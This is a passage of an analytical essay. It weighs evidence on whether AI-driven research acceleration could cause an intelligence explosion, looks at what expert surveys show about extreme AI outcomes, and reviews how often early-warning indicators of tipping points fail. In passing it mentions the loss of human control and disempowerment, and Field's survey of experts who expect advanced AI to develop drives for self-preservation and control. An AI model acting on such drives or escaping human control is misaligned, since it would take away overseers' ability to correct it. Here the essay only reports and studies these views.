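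Even a true fourfold gain per person would not quadruple research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. The comparison also involves different models. The staff were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point difference is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

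All of this suggests that the 9% average is too high. But the average could understate the loop's current strength. If the first eight of the 16 points brought no gain and the last eight brought all of it, the current gain would be 19% per point. The table shows how much such changes affect the result.

| Assumption | Research gain per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 9% | 0.56 |
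| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain, but people are a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points | 19% | 1.13 |
| Original gain, but efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 1.18 |

The last row matters because estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5 times a year for the early stage of training small models to ten times a year for the whole process. Their figure for research effort is also a guess, since companies don't publish their spending on running AI for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is below 1.

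Cunningham and colleagues have better evidence that the loop is getting stronger than for any particular estimate of its strength. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since GPT-2 did not write useful code or run experiments. In a February progress report, METR (2026) also found signs that newer models speed programmers up. Its earlier study had found that early-2025 models slowed experienced programmers down. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

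### Estimates of the return to research

If AI takes over all the research work and the stock of chips is fixed, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. The other two parts of the loop then multiply to 1, so the loop's strength equals the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of that return, about 1, would then put AI research right at the threshold.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this ratio central to the debate in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research inputs had grown, and estimated the ratio at 1 to 4. Later work by Davidson and Houlden and by Ho and Whitfill estimated it from computer vision and language models, and an earlier study by Erdil and colleagues used chess programs. Tadepalli collects these estimates and adds his own, based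 mainly on the cost of running a model to reach a fixed score.

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
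| Tadepalli | AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The result also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5 times) by the logarithm of yearly staff growth (about 2.4 times). If research effort had grown as fast as the world's supply of AI chips, 3.3 times a year, the same calculation would give 0.77. In his simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all his other inputs would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of runs with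 the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of runs in the fastest fifth.

### Whether experiments are a bottleneck

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other development work rather than to the final training of its products. If AI supplies a hundred times as much research labor but the chips stay the same, the benefit depends on how well labor can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is 0 if the two are needed in fixed proportions, as with drivers and taxis, and is higher the more easily one can replace the other.

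Here is the increase in research from a hundredfold increase in labor, using the economists' standard formula and assuming that labor and experiments start out equally important:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power is 0.5, even infinite labor would only double the pace of research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labor and computing power. Their estimate depended on what they assumed about experiments. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the data suggest that software progress alone can't cause an intelligence explosion.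 If small experiments remain informative, labor may be a good substitute for computing power.

It is unclear whether more researchers could make up for limited computing power. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, but researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research could improve those predictions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest settling the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

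Researchers also disagree about whether better algorithms need bigger training runs to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress had been faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is computing power for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing. The capability response would then fall to zero until companies had more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their employers kept building larger ones. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different algorithms.

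### Temporary growth spurts

The loop's gain could also rise above 1 and then fall back below it. AI is better at some kinds of research than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts. AI might help most where it can easily check its results, such as in making models run faster, and least in designing new kinds of model.

Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5, and no further improvement to it can bring the total below 50. Reducing that stage's computing use by 1% lowers the total by 0.5% at the start, by 0.09% after a tenfold improvement, and by 0.01% after a hundredfold improvement. A feedback loop that depends on improving this stage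 therefore weakens as the stage becomes more efficient, unless AI starts improving the other stage too.

Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, further optimization can at most double its speed on that chip. A correct measurement of the loop during a spurt of progress could therefore be a poor guide to the following year.

### What companies report about output

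Most figures companies publish describe how much work AI does. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

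A July note by METR (2026) estimates how much research output increases when researchers produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives an increase of √8, or about 2.8 times. This assumes that the extra code is as good and as concise as the old code. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that some of the work would not have happened without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the four-year figure overstates the gain in research if the company would never have spent that long on them.

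OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports similar findings. By mid-August, the company's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in its research organization. But they did little high-level planning, and people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' time.

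OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models. If every project needs both kinds of work, the coding limits how much automating the monitoring can speed up a project.

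OpenAI's September post also contains some evidence on deliberate damping. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra models because of their possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%, but researchers moved chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. Restricting one part of the loop therefore had little effect on total training, although OpenAI did not measure whether the replacement work was equally valuable.

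### Whether capabilities are growing faster

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

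METR's staff tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the staff were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

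Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The difference between just under two and just over two is small for such an uncertain quantity, but the public wording suggested a clearer result than the company had.

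Progress in capabilities has sped up by a similar amount before. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through problems step by step, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. AI agents did little of the research at that time, so a new training method can double the pace of progress without a strong feedback loop. The 80% that METR attributes to AI therefore matters as much as the doubling.

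A doubled pace doesn't imply a loop strength above 1 either. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if staff and chips keep growing at steady rates, a constant loop strength s below 1 eventually makes capability grow 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would without feedback. A strength of 0.5 would therefore double the pace, which would then level off. With a strength of 1.2, the pace would also double at some point, but it would keep rising. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to see whether the pace levels off or keeps rising, after subtracting the effect of additional staff and chips.

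### Why a strength above one would not establish bistability

If companies published all the missing data and the product of the three elasticities came out at exactly 1.2, this would show that AI research could accelerate with fixed numbers of people and chips, but not that the research had two stable states.

In the town where people needed two recommendations, a percentage response above 1 marked the border between two stable states, but only because users were always leaving. Companies don't steadily lose the algorithms they have discovered, so capability rises whether the strength is above or below 1, and the strength affects only how the percentage growth rate changes over time.

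The measured strength also applies only to the current level of capability. Bistability depends on how gains and losses compare across a range of levels, and a loop with a strength of 1.2 today might have a strength of 0.5 after a growth spurt. Direct evidence of two states could come from comparing two companies that lost different amounts of computing power and later got it all back. If the company with the smaller loss returned to its former pace and the other stayed at a slower one, despite having the same staff and chips as before, that would suggest two stable states. Published data on research speed contain no such comparison.

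The three elasticities also don't describe human control or the value of the future. In the earlier example, a faster rise in AI capability pushed human control past its border, but the example assumed that control has such a border. Data on staff, chips and benchmark scores can't establish whether that border exists.

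## What surveys and forecasts show about extreme outcomes

Data on staff and chips show how fast AI research moves, but the only numbers on how well or badly it will turn out are people's forecasts. Most of the famous forecasts give only a single probability of disaster. Someone who gives a 20% chance of extinction might expect utopia otherwise, or might expect ordinary life to continue. To tell these views apart, a survey has to ask people to assign probabilities to a range of outcomes.

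### Five possible outcomes

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It is the largest survey to ask researchers how likely different long-run outcomes are. It asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five descriptions of the long-run effect on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for the 2,704 who answered.

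| Long-run effect on humanity | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 5% |

The average distribution has one peak, at "on balance good", and falls on both sides. The two extremes together get 32%, less than the 40% they would get if everyone spread their probability evenly.

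This is evidence that the all-or-nothing view doesn't describe what researchers expect. But the number of peaks in the distribution depends on the scale used, and the survey's categories don't measure how much of the possible value a future achieves. The survey therefore can't settle the philosophical dispute over whether most futures in which humanity survives are close to the best possible.

The answers also depend on how the question is worded. When asked directly, respondents to the same survey gave a mean probability of 16.2% that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. This is well above the 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes, even though extinction was the example given for that category. Some respondents may have counted disempowerment as bad rather than extremely bad, but seeing the alternatives listed may also have led people to assign the worst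 one a lower probability. If so, surveys with questions only about doom could make the bad peak look larger than it is in people's full forecasts.

### Averages and individuals

The average of several forecasts can look very different from the individual forecasts. The table shows three hypothetical groups whose members divide their probability among a bad, a middling and a good future, in that order.

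| Forecasts in the group | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Everyone says 45%, 10%, 45% | 45%, 10%, 45% |
| Half say 85%, 10%, 5% and half say 5%, 10%, 85% | 45%, 10%, 45% |
| A fifth say 45%, 10%, 45% and the rest say 10%, 80%, 10% | 17%, 66%, 17% |

The first two groups have the same average forecast, which has two peaks. Everyone in the first group expects one extreme or the other, while each person in the second expects one particular outcome, but they disagree about which. The third group's average forecast has a single peak, although a fifth of its members expect one extreme or the other.

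An average forecast can have one peak even when every individual forecast has two, if the peaks are in different places. Suppose one person gives five outcomes probabilities of 10%, 40%, 10%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 20%, 10%, 50%, 10% and 10%. Each forecast has two peaks, but the average is 15%, 25%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which has only one. Averaging is less likely to hide peaks at the two extremes. If everyone thought each extreme was more likely than a neutral result, the average would show the same pattern. In the AI Impacts survey, "extremely bad" gets less than half as much probability as "neutral" on average, so not every respondent holds that view.

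Not everyone in the survey expected two extremes, but a minority could have. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. This doesn't show that their forecasts had two peaks, because someone who assigns 5%, 25%, 40%, 25% and 5% to the five outcomes, from best to worst, also gives some probability to both extremes but has a single peak in the middle. Only one respondent in ten put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 25% or more, so at most about a tenth could have shared a belief like Amodei's, with a quarter of the probability on disaster and the rest on triumph. Up to 38% could have held a belief with a smaller bad peak, because that many gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

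AI Impacts has published the anonymized responses, so anyone could count the two-peaked forecasts directly. A more useful analysis would compare respondents' forecasts with their views on RSI. The survey asked 299 of them how likely it was that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. If those who thought this more likely also put more probability on both extremes and less on the middle, that would show that researchers connect RSI with bimodal outcomes.

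Even a two-peaked forecast from one person would be little evidence of how AI development behaves, because it may only reflect uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Respondents who have never thought about self-improvement loops could also give one-peaked forecasts of a process that has two stable states.

### The newer panel

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not yet published the results by October 2025, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more recent figures. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

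The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists divided their probability among levels of impact that AI might have on society by 2040. They used the statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9, 11% to level 10 and the remaining 30% to lower levels. Superforecasters' figures were almost the same.

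Again the average has one peak, but the scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good or bad. Human extinction and utopia would both be at or near level 10, so someone sure that one or the other would happen by 2040 would have a single peak there. The 11% that experts gave this level suggests that few of them expect such extremes by then. They could still expect them later, since the median expert's date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050.

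Individual answers moved toward the middle of the scale's upper half rather than its top. Among experts who had also answered in 2025, the share who rated level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%, but the group's average expected level rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

LEAP also asked about the speed of progress by 2030, and people have often misread the result. In the original wording, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches a "rapid" scenario and 28% will choose a "slow" one, which leaves about half for the scenario in between. These are forecasts of how a panel will vote, so the 23% isn't the probability of rapid progress. An expert certain of moderately fast progress might still predict that 23% of panelists would call it rapid.

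Statisticians separate uncertainty from disagreement by dividing the total variance of a set of forecasts into the average variance within each person's forecast and the variance between people's central expectations. If a bad future scores 0, a middling one 50 and a good one 100, all the variance in the first imaginary group comes from individual uncertainty, while 71% of the variance in the second comes from disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each part made up roughly half of the total across the panel's questions. Experts are therefore both unsure and divided, but the split doesn't show how many peaks the distribution has, because overlapping bell curves with different centers could produce the same proportions.

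### Two camps of experts

Some evidence suggests that experts form opposing groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with AI research or engineering experience and described two worldviews. People with the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People with the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

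Field identified these worldviews from correlations between answers. Those correlations don't require two separate groups of experts, because they would also appear if experts were spread evenly from unconcerned to very concerned. Height, weight and shoe size, for example, are correlated even though many people are of medium size.

The spread of the answers gives little sign of extreme polarization. On the survey's scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation would be 2 if respondents split equally between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", and 1.4 if they were spread evenly across all five points. The standard deviations for Field's nine statements ranged from 1.0 to 1.3. Two milder camps remain possible, because an equal split between 2 and 4 would give a standard deviation of 1. But the supposed camps agreed on a good deal, and 77% of the sample thought technical researchers should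 be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The divide is partly between professions. Safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Field also found that the least concerned participants knew the least about AI safety concepts, and recommends explaining them better. Causation could run the other way, though, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

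*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) links the two worldviews to low and high estimates of the chance of catastrophe. If the link holds, each camp could have a one-peaked forecast, as in the second imaginary group, and only the combined forecast would have two peaks. Field's questions can't confirm this, because they measured agreement with statements instead of the probabilities people assign to different futures.

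Survey results also depend on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event began, its audience gave extinction or severe disempowerment an average chance of 50.5%. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend and answered a slightly different version of the question. Combining the two samples would produce two clusters of estimates, largely because the groups were recruited differently.

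### Forecasts of takeoff speed

Survey respondents' estimates of whether an intelligence explosion would bring a tenfold acceleration were spread across the range rather than clustered at the two extremes. AI Impacts reports that of the 299 who rated the argument for it, 23% gave the argument a 20% or lower chance of being correct, 24% chose 21–40%, 24% chose 41–60%, 20% chose 61–80% and 9% chose more than 80%.

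Other respondents estimated how soon a dramatic acceleration, such as a tenfold one, would follow once machines could outperform people at every task. The median answers were a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within thirty. A typical respondent therefore put much of the probability between two and thirty years, whereas someone who expected either an immediate explosion or none at all would put very little there. Both medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

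Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a more detailed estimate in a 2025 Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated about a 60% chance that, if AI had fully automated AI research, better software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They gave about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period.

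Their forecast gives a 20% chance to explosions of more than ten years of progress and 40% to anything under three years, including no explosion. That leaves about 40% for the range between three and ten years. A forecast with two peaks and a gap in this range would put much less probability there. Their method makes such a gap unlikely because it draws uncertain inputs, such as the returns to research effort, from continuous ranges. As in the growth models, returns just below and just above 1 give similar results for a long time, so the threshold at 1 doesn't create a gap.

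### Extinction and abundance on one chart

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a 2025 Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr, includes a chart that shows the all-or-nothing view especially clearly. The chart extends the history of US output per person into several possible futures. In one, output soars as machines end scarcity. In another, it falls to zero because humanity is extinct. Other lines fall between these two and show AI changing growth only slightly or not at all.

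The chart shows scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Wynne and Derr wrote that there was little evidence for giving either extreme much weight, and they expected AI to raise living standards much as earlier technologies had. Citing the chart as a forecast of two extreme outcomes leaves out the scenarios they considered likely.

Economists also tend to forecast moderate outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists and 52 AI experts, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026. One set of questions assumed rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050 in that scenario, compared with 2% if progress was slow. The AI experts' median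 for rapid progress was 5.3%. An economy doubles in about 20 years at 3.5% growth and in about 35 years at 2%. These medians don't show whether some forecasters saw a small chance of collapse or explosive growth, but the typical forecaster didn't think that very capable AI would force the economy to an extreme.

Health forecasts are similar. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected these diseases to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. A gap of 1.15 million deaths is enormous, but it is a difference of degree.

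### How far to trust the forecasts

Experts' forecasts of AI's abilities can go out of date quickly. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, though *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts gave only 30%. In the spring 2026 wave of LEAP, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for one model on May 8, before that wave had closed.

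Small changes in wording can also move estimates by decades. The 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues think such effects suggest that even the combined answers aren't an accurate guide.

Nobody can yet check forecasts of whether the long-run future will be good or bad, so they have no comparable record. Experts' estimates of the chance of extreme outcomes have not risen as they have come to expect faster progress, so underestimating the speed of AI need not mean underestimating that chance. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, while the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. The combined probability of extremely good and extremely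 bad outcomes also fell slightly. The later survey covered more venues, so some of the change may reflect who answered.

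## How early-warning indicators work and how often they fail

Researchers can measure how a system behaves now instead of forecasting where it will end up. Ecologists and climate scientists do this with early-warning indicators, which are statistics meant to detect critical slowing down before a stable state becomes unstable. The theory has done well in laboratory experiments but much less well elsewhere.

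### From slow recovery to variance and correlation

Let x be a system's distance from its stable state. After a small disturbance, the system returns at a speed proportional to that distance:

dx/dt = −kx

The recovery rate k is the negative of the slope at the stable state. For the messaging service that needs two recommendations, k is 0.6 when the feedback gain is 2.5. A disturbance shrinks to e^(−k) of its size in one unit of time. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) calls 1/k the return time.

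Researchers can rarely disturb an ocean current on purpose, so they use the random disturbances that affect it anyway. Suppose this noise adds σ² to the variance of x per unit of time. Over a short interval dt, recovery multiplies x by 1 − k dt, which lowers its variance, V, by about 2kV dt, while noise adds σ² dt. The variance settles where these are equal:

V = σ²/(2k)

If a reading is x, the reading one unit of time later is e^(−k)x plus new noise independent of x. The correlation between readings one unit apart, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is therefore e^(−k). If k falls from 1 to 0.1 and the noise stays constant, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance rises tenfold.

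How k falls depends on the type of bifurcation. For a saddle-node, *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) uses an equation that reduces to dx/dt = x² − μ when nothing is drifting, where x is the system's state and μ is the distance to the bifurcation. The stable state is at −√μ, and its recovery rate k is 2√μ. If μ shrinks steadily to zero over a century, k is still half its original value after 75 years and falls to a tenth only in year 99.

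The messaging service shows the same late change as its gain falls toward the tipping point at 2:

| Feedback gain g | Users | Recovery rate k | Correlation one time unit apart | Variance, compared with first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 1,558 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| 2.05 | 1,250 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| 2.02 | 1,152 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 4.3 |

At a gain of 2.2, the service has covered 60% of the distance to collapse, but the correlation has risen only from 0.55 to 0.66. An observer with noisy data could easily miss a change that small.

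### Yeast and a lake

The clearest success comes from *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012). Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell benefits from sugar that its neighbors release, and growth per cell is about 40% higher at intermediate densities than at low ones. Every day, the researchers moved a small fraction of each population, such as one part in 750, to fresh medium, so a higher dilution factor works like a higher death rate.

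The researchers started populations at many densities under eight dilution factors, which let them locate the stable density and the lower threshold separating survival from collapse. At dilution factors from 500 to 1,600, whether a population survived depended on its starting density. At higher factors, every population collapsed.

They then tracked at least 46 populations for five days around the surviving state. Closer to the tipping point, the standard deviation of population density more than doubled, and it rose more than fourfold as a share of the mean. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated grew from less than two days to more than a week. The fluctuations began to grow at a dilution factor of about 1,000, well before the collapse. Other researchers had proposed skewness, a measure of how lopsided the fluctuations are, as a warning sign, but it showed no consistent change.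 The team also gave some populations a one-day dose of salt. Those at low dilution factors recovered, and those at higher ones died out.

This is strong evidence for the theory, and a later reanalysis of the same data, *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, reproduced the trends. The result is weaker evidence that anyone could forecast a collapse, because the researchers compared dozens of populations held at known distances from a tipping point they had already located. A forecaster usually has only one record and doesn't know where the tipping point is.

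A whole-lake experiment by Stephen Carpenter and colleagues, published in 2011, came closer to real conditions. Over three years they gradually added predatory fish to one lake and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. Dai and colleagues count this among the successes, but note that the prediction of a saddle-node in the lake came from models. Only one lake received the fish, so the experiment can't show how often adding them would produce a signal.

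### The dispute over the Atlantic

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Its collapse would severely affect the world's climate. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, looked for rising variance and autocorrelation in about 150 years of sea surface temperatures from part of the North Atlantic, which they used as a proxy for the current's strength. Their 95% range for the date of a collapse was 2025 to 2095. They also wrote that such a record only "marginally" meets the conditions for an early warning.

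*Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Chen and Tung, 2023) questions the data behind an earlier warning by Niklas Boers. Chen and Tung found that the apparent loss of stability depended on low variance in the early decades, when many areas of the ocean had no measurements. Below the surface of the subpolar Atlantic, coverage never exceeded 50%. The apparent rise in variance could therefore come from changes in how people observed the ocean.

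Another problem is that the Atlantic circulation can collapse in simulations without the usual signals. *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023) applied the standard analysis to a collapse in a detailed climate model and found no consistent rise in variance or autocorrelation. Both could rise within a 300-year stretch but declined over longer periods as the collapse approached. In an older simulation, described in *Deep ocean early warning signals of an Atlantic MOC collapse* (2014), the circulation collapsed in year 874, and neither variance nor autocorrelation gave any warning. A different statistic gave a warning in year 738, but it lasted only 44 years.

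Part of the difficulty is knowing what to measure. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) reports that in one simulated collapse, variability fell in as many regions as it rose. According to the same paper, an extrapolated tipping date depends heavily on the variable used, since a variable may not follow the saddle-node formula until the system is extremely close to tipping. The 2023 simulation study proposes monitoring the fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, a choice based on the physics of this current.

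These objections show that the 95% confidence range of 2025 to 2095 depends on assumptions whose uncertainty it doesn't include. The circulation could still be at risk, and the simulation study itself concludes that it is heading toward a tipping point.

### No slowing before seizures

Several researchers had suggested that an epileptic seizure is a critical transition preceded by critical slowing down. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, tested this on 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes at about 1,650 sites inside the skulls of 28 patients. They found no evidence of critical slowing down before the 105 seizures recorded.

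The team calculated variance and autocorrelation in windows of about 20 seconds, then compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording. To see what chance would produce, they repeated the comparison with 19 sets of shuffled seizure times. About one site in seven passed this test, and most of those showed faster recovery before a seizure, which they call "critical speeding up". Signs of slowing remained in only two or three patients, at 1–2% of their sites. Both indicators followed a strong daily rhythm, which could easily be mistaken for a warning in a shorter recording.

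Researchers have found predictors of seizures using other methods, so the failure was specific to these indicators. Wilkat and colleagues suggest that a gradual approach to a bifurcation may be too simple a description of how seizures begin.

### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Many apparent successes come from historical records that researchers chose because they knew a collapse had occurred. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this to a California criminal case. The prosecution won a conviction by arguing that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1-in-12-million chance of matching the culprit's description. But several innocent people might match in a population of millions, and the state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968.

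To test for a similar error, they simulated 1,000 populations whose births followed the same S-shaped curve as recruitment in the town where people need two recommendations. They held all conditions constant, so no population was approaching a bifurcation, but 266 still collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before these 266 collapses than in the simulations as a whole.

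This happens because a population can cross the border by chance only through a rapid series of losses, which looks in the data like a large and strongly correlated fluctuation. These cases don't count as correct warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still being pulled back toward its stable state when the warning appeared and would probably have recovered. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), a follow-up by the same two researchers, adds that large chance deviations raise the variance even when no collapse follows.

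Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a saddle-node model to each of the 266 records and found no sign of an approaching bifurcation in any. That method is stricter because it requires a specific pattern of change rather than any upward trend. Experiments with many replicates avoid the bias altogether because researchers can count every population, including the survivors.

Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, reviewed 229 papers that applied the indicators to real data. Of these, 67.8% reported success, 24.7% had mixed results and 3.4% reported failure. Dakos and colleagues caution that most of the studies looked back at known tipping points and that journals favor positive results. Both biases make the published success rate hard to interpret.

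### How common false alarms are

Measuring false alarms requires data from systems that didn't tip. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used plankton records from nine lakes. They classified the changes in each lake and found only four that looked like jumps between stable states. They then tested the indicators on 44 records that led up to such a jump and 242 that did not.

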